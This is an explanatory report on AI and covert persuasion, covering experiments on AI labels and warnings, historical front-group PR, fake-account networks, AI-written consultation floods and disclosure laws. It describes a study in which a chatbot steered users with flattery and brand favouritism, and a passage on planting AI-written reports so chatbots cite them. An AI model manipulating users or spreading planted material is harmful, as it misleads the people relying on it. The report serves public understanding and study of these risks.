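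Studies of AI labels on written messages give similar results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Attributing them to an AI model changed that effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0).

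| What people learned beforehand | Study | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| The chatbot's content is AI-generated | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| AI can be biased despite efforts to balance it | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| AI can have motives and may present one side | Orchinik and Rand | −48% |
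| This chatbot's goal and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About −50% |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −23% to −28% |

### Why does an AI label do so little?

Labels may have made no difference in conversations with AI because people already knew what they were talking to. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of participants in every group realized they were talking to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. But this can't explain the result for written messages. When Gallegos and colleagues left the label off, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message. The label was therefore new information to most readers who saw it, but they were just as persuaded as those who didn't.

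A better explanation is that people who learn that a machine wrote an argument still don't know why someone wanted them to read it. They may think the machine is neutral. Telling them the motive gives them a reason to look for what the argument leaves out.

This would also explain why two general warnings had such different results. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice, which had no detectable effect, presented bias as a flaw that remained despite efforts to prevent it. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives and manipulation. But a motive doesn't seem to be necessary, because the message about ChatGPT's training data described any slant as inadvertent, and it was apparently enough to portray the chatbot as favoring the other side.

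Earlier studies are less consistent about labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical ones with a human label, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as coming from an AI. But both results are about how people judged the messages, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that these ratings don't necessarily predict whether a message changes anyone's mind.

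### Would warnings work outside an experiment?

All the successful warnings about political persuasion came just before the conversation. A public campaign or a school lesson would usually come months earlier, and people would have to remember it at the right moment.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found that the timing of a warning can matter even within a single session. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without a warning, and 53.7% when a second program warned them as each attempt appeared. Briefing people about these tactics beforehand did not significantly help, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

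An advance warning may have worked in Orchinik and Rand's study because the chatbots argued for one side throughout, so the warning applied to nearly everything they wrote. A chatbot that helps plan a trip is useful most of the time, so the user has to pick out the few replies that deserve suspicion, which most people can't do. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time, although it was associated with the highest rate of compliance (77%).

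A warning that appears during the conversation solves the timing problem, but people may stop noticing it if they see it often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to repeated computer warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. None of these experiments followed people who saw the same warning every day for weeks. If chatbots displayed one above every conversation, users might soon ignore it, as most people ignore cookie notices.

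A disclosure also has to be true. A campaign that planned to mislead people could state a harmless-looking purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue for disclosures that are binding and open to audit. The EU rule that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, a kind of disclosure that made no difference in the researchers' experiment.

On the other hand, participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Voters who read that a campaign's chatbot was trying to change their minds could close the window, so a warning might reduce persuasion more in real life by reducing the number of conversations. After seeing the instructions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, which fits the backlash that Velez and colleagues predicted.

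But a warning doesn't fully protect people from persuasion. Participants who had seen the chatbot's full instructions still moved by 6.3 points. That is close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, although the two studies used different issues.

### When suspicion blocks the truth

DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to stay truthful and argue for the consensus among economists, so the 28% reduction was in how well it corrected mistakes. People who thought the chatbot favoured the other party wrote more and argued more, even though most economists would accept its argument. They also became 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let an AI challenge their views again.

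General suspicion of chatbots is most useful where most of their persuasion is misleading. Suppose 80 of every 100 conversations move someone 10 points towards the truth and 20 move someone 10 points away, for a net gain of 600 points. A warning that halves the effect of every conversation also halves that gain, to 300. If the proportions were reversed, the same warning would reduce a net loss of 600 points to 300.

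A better warning would make people resist false or one-sided arguments more than accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this, because their political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. They found that general trust in AI barely changed, which is encouraging, but people could keep trusting AI in general and still reject a particular correction they needed to hear.

### Will people trust chatbots more than they trusted advertisers?

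For decades, only about one American in ten has told Gallup that people in advertising have high standards of honesty. People seem to trust chatbots more, although pollsters rarely ask about the two in the same way. In a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

People may act on a chatbot's advice more readily than their survey answers suggest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. In their own experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the steered recommendations, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

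People go to chatbots for help and often get it, which gives chatbots an advantage that advertisements never had. Someone whose chatbot has fixed a spreadsheet and explained a medical letter has some reason to believe what it tells them about taxes. Most people also hadn't yet associated chatbots with a political side. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, most participants who saw no message about bias had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics.

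Trust in chatbots may not last. Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have warned that models reproduce racial and gender bias. AI companies and their executives have become large political donors, which has inspired a "QuitGPT" movement on the left. Among people in an experiment who saw no message about bias, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. A single reading of the strongest message about bias lowered general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations. Years of similar attacks from politicians could lower it much further.

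Trust in chatbots will probably hold up best on practical questions, where people can often see whether the advice worked. People can rarely check answers about politics, and their trust there may come to depend on which side they think a chatbot is on, as it often does with news. Distrust would then protect them mainly from chatbots they associate with the other party, and they might examine their own side's chatbots less carefully than they do now.

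## Can AI reproduce front groups and hidden sponsorship?

AI can easily imitate the many supporters a front group claims to have. It is much worse at supplying the credibility of the doctors, scientists and human rights groups whose endorsements made earlier campaigns convincing. Most of the fake accounts investigators exposed in 2025 and 2026 seem to have had almost no audience. Mass-produced comments to regulators are more worrying, because some officials judge public opinion partly by how many letters they get.

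Much of twentieth-century PR was aimed at officials and journalists, and it needed only the appearance of public support. If a senator believes voters are angry, it matters little to the client whether they are. The AMA relied on this when it gave civic clubs ready-made resolutions, and so did some campaigns over foreign policy.

### Bernays and Guatemala

In 1952 Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, began taking uncultivated land from large estates and giving it to peasants. The biggest landowner was United Fruit, an American banana company. Guatemala offered to pay owners the value they had declared for tax, which in United Fruit's case was very low. The US State Department demanded many times more on the company's behalf.

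Bernays had worked for United Fruit since the 1940s. He supplied newspapers with material about communist influence in Guatemala, and from January 1952 he also arranged two-week tours of Central America for groups of American editors and reporters at the company's expense. Thomas McCann, who worked in the company's PR department, later wrote that it was hard to call this manipulation when "the victims proved so eager for the experience". The journalists wrote under their own names, so most readers had no reason to suspect that one side in a land dispute had organized the trips.

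In June 1954 a small rebel force that the CIA had organized invaded Guatemala, and Árbenz resigned. Historians can document the press tours and the articles that followed, but they can't show that the coup depended on them. The Truman administration had approved an earlier plot in 1952, when the tours had barely begun. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed Árbenz's widow and Guatemalan communist leaders, found that Árbenz really was close to the communists and that they had helped to draft the land reform. American officials knew about this from their own reports, not just from newspapers. United Fruit also had friends in Washington without Bernays's help. Yet within a week of Árbenz's resignation the Justice Department sued the company as a monopoly, which fits poorly with the idea that it directed American policy.

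The coverage may have helped more modestly, by leaving the administration with few critics at home. Bernays's own account isn't reliable enough to show whether it did. In *'Words As (Rubber) Bullets'*, van der Padt (2021) checked his memoirs against other sources and found wrong dates and unsupported claims of nationwide coverage. The thesis concludes that his work for political clients such as Calvin Coolidge and Herbert Hoover did little to change policy or elections.

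### The Nayirah testimony

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Within two weeks Hill & Knowlton, the firm that had run the tobacco industry's research committee, was working for a new organization called Citizens for a Free Kuwait. The Kuwaiti government gave the organization about $11.9 million, though the name suggested a popular movement. Seventy-eight individuals gave $17,861 between them, about 0.15% of the total. Hill & Knowlton received most of the money.

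On 10 October 1990 a 15-year-old girl, introduced only as Nayirah, told the Congressional Human Rights Caucus that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on a hospital floor to die. Hill & Knowlton had helped prepare her. The event looked like an official hearing, but the caucus was an informal group of congressmen and its witnesses were not under oath. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Human rights investigators who visited Kuwait after the war found no evidence that soldiers had killed babies in this way. Amnesty International repeated a version of the story in December 1990 and withdrew it the following April.

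Hill & Knowlton got the story in front of Congress and the press, but the evidence doesn't show that the story led to the war. President George H. W. Bush repeated it several times, and MacArthur counted seven senators who used it in the debate on authorizing war. The Senate voted in favour by 52 to 47, so the resolution would have failed if three senators had switched. But senators often cite a story to support a decision they have already made, and nobody has shown that three votes depended on this one. Iraq had also invaded its neighbour and killed civilians there, and the UN had already authorized force. The political scientist John Mueller, who collected the polls, found that public support for war changed little in the months before it began.

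A language model could have drafted Nayirah's testimony, but it could not have supplied the weeping girl who delivered it, the congressmen who heard it, or the respected human rights group that repeated the story.

### Fake accounts with almost no audience

The best-known recent case involves Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The accounts had posted thousands of times over the previous year, mainly against limits on selling advanced chips to China. They posed as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. After a damaging news story about Nvidia's chief executive, six of them defended him in nearly the same words.

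Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nobody has established who paid for the posts. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and couldn't identify their source. The network also backs one side in Sudan's civil war, so its operator probably has several clients. It's unclear how much of the writing AI did, since a small office could produce a few thousand short posts in a year without it. Tadepalli doubts that anonymous accounts like these changed anyone's mind, but nobody has measured their effect.

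Operators who use a commercial chatbot risk having the company read what they type. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. One probably belonged to a private technology firm working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills, and had ChatGPT polish internal reports on how to build believable Facebook accounts and avoid detection. The second group produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs, and one of its members called its social media accounts a "water army". Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response.

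X later announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, including 200 that posted about American AI and energy policy. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at Stanford, thinks this was probably in part the network OpenAI had described. She warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

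Covert influence campaigns usually drew little engagement even before ChatGPT. DiResta's group examined 705,864 tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had tried to influence the 2022 American midterms, and 84% received no likes. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, fared little better with AI-written text. OpenAI reports that in some cases the only visible views of Spamouflage's posts came from the investigators.

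These cases probably make covert AI persuasion look less effective than it is, because networks that blend in well are harder to find. AI companies also can't watch people who run their own models. Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was probably using modified copies of a downloadable Meta model. According to The Jerusalem Post, groups in China, Iran and Israel have used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots.

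A client can also reach an audience through people who already have one, as Bernays recommended. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to stop China from getting advanced chips. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. If someone did, they were paying for an existing audience, which the 400 fake accounts lacked.

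### Flooding the regulators

Public consultations are an easier target than social media because officials have to deal with the comments people send them, so a fake comment doesn't need to attract an audience first.

Hidden sponsorship doesn't require AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes how telecom companies' contractors filed comments under the names of dead or invented people. Three more recent cases involve automation or AI. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation of a campaign against fees on gas heaters. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*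 (2026) summarizes work by Dutch broadcasters. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports on research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who used a freedom of information request.

| Consultation | Suspect responses | Who was behind them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality, 2017 | Nearly 18 million of 22 million | About 8.5 million came from a campaign that broadband companies funded; a student sent most of the rest | Rules repealed |
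| UK smoking and vaping, 2023 | 90,835 of 118,756 | Unknown | Officials excluded them, and a ban on disposable vapes went ahead |
| Southern California gas heaters, 2025 | More than 20,000 | A consultant using the company CiviClick; funder unknown | Board rejected the fees 7–5 |
| EU tobacco rules, 2026 | 22,500 of about 65,000 examined | Mostly a Philip Morris tool | Revision still under way in July 2026 |

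The label "suspect" covers quite different kinds of responses. The British responses contained no writing at all, and all but two answered just three multiple-choice questions. Journalists, including Bowthorpe (2026) in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, attributed them to AI, but a simple script could have submitted them.

In the European case, most of the people were probably real. Posters in tobacco shops and emails to customers led smokers to a website called "Your Voice Your Choice", which mentioned Philip Morris only in small print. Users answered a few questions, and a tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. It offered eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases it added arguments that the user hadn't selected. The company, quoted in Torbidoni (2026), said it was "committed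 to facilitating participation". This defence has some merit, since smokers are entitled to object to tobacco rules and many people write badly. But officials who read 20,000 different letters would naturally assume that each sender had thought about the subject, when the tool had supplied much of the reasoning.

Of these cases, the California campaign comes closest to having a known effect. The air-quality agency usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but CiviClick contacted more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages, though it's unclear what part AI played. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the messages had almost certainly influenced the board, and the result would have been reversed if two members had voted the other way. However, the local US attorney had threatened to sue over any such rule, almost 40 local governments opposed it, and about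 250 people joined the meeting to argue on both sides. Any of these, or the messages, could have decided the vote.

### Can officials tell?

Endorsements worked in the older campaigns because the doctors and scientists involved had reputations to lose, which a fake account with no history lacks. Some operators try to invent a reputation, and others steal one. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) describes Kremlin-linked operators who fabricated experts and "expert centres" in Israel. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* says the European Commission received what it believed were fake submissions in the names of real public health experts.

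But a letter from a constituent depends much less on the writer's standing than a letter from a doctor does, and AI can write constituent letters well. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,100 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the rest. The response rate for GPT-3's emails was less than 2 percentage points lower. This suggests that most offices either couldn't tell the difference or didn't look for one, though a reply doesn't mean that the email changed a vote.

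Checking afterwards is possible but slow. The California agency wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were genuine, but even one denial would justify a larger check.

It would help if officials gave less weight to the number of comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law doesn't require federal agencies to consider that number. A good argument carries the same weight however many people send it. But elected boards are free to consider the number, and reporters usually do. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public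 total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested the loophole and raised one total from 310 to over a million. Newspapers had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed change to research grants when the true number was about 164,000.

Fake support can also discredit genuine support. DiResta notes that politicians inflated X's count of 200 accounts to 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. Many Americans really do worry about their electricity bills, and officials who don't want to listen to them can now dismiss their opposition as fake.

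### Planting material for chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web can make an unknown source seem more credible by citing it. Someone who trusts the chatbot may accept a citation to a think tank they have never heard of, much as newspaper readers in 1952 accepted reports from Guatemala because they trusted the reporter.

*DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Israel hired a firm run by Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, partly to influence chatbots' answers about Gaza. Israel also paid another company to run a think tank that published 124 reports, largely written by AI, in nine days. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity have cited the material. These facts came out through filings with the US Justice Department. Nobody knows how many users saw the citations or whether they believed them.

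Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a Russian operation before the American midterms, run by the Social Design Agency and a partner company. More than 1,000 accounts spread posts from about 50 fake personas, and many of the posts linked to copies of Israeli and French news sites. Real users mostly ignored the posts. But Google has indexed the invented articles, and Alethea warns that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite them.

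How often this works is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues ran their own tests that year and found such claims in only 5% of answers, mainly on obscure questions that few reliable sites had covered. NewsGuard had chosen claims that it knew the network was spreading, so its figure probably doesn't show how often chatbots repeat them in ordinary use. Planting sources probably works best on topics where a chatbot can find little else.

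### Disclosure laws, old and new

American law has mostly dealt with hidden sponsorship by requiring people to reveal it. Since 1927, broadcasters have had to announce who paid for what they air. In 1934 a congressional committee investigating Nazi propaganda questioned Ivy Lee about his work for the German chemical company I.G. Farben. Four years later, Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act allows PR for foreign clients but requires many of the people who do it in the United States to register with the Justice Department and report what they do and what they are paid.

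These reports have been more useful to journalists than to the public. The figures for Citizens for a Free Kuwait and the details of Israel's chatbot contracts come from them. But people who watched Nayirah didn't learn from them who her father was. The act is also hard to enforce against people who work from abroad under false names.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires advertisements to name their sponsor and state whether they target particular groups. Google and Meta responded by ending sales of political advertisements in the EU. The EU's AI Act also has transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026 and require publishers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a PR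 firm could probably comply by having an employee read each article.

By late 2025, 28 US states had passed laws on AI-generated election material. Most require a label, and some ban deceptive material close to an election. California requires political committees to label advertisements created or substantially altered with AI. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a broader California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated free speech.

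Most of the AI rules require disclosure that a machine made something, but in the experiments on labels, this disclosure made no difference to persuasion. The EU's advertising rules require naming the sponsor, which is closer to the warnings about motive that did work. But those rules don't cover a fake letter from a citizen, because it isn't an advertisement.

California has started to deal with the letters. According to GovBuddy (2026), a bill that became law on 30 September 2026 excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" under the state's rules on public meetings and public records. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as a tool against fraudulent participation. The law would probably not have stopped the campaign over gas heaters, because those messages went out in the names of human residents. The board would have learned more from knowing who had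 paid for the campaign, but the consultant who ran it did not answer that question.
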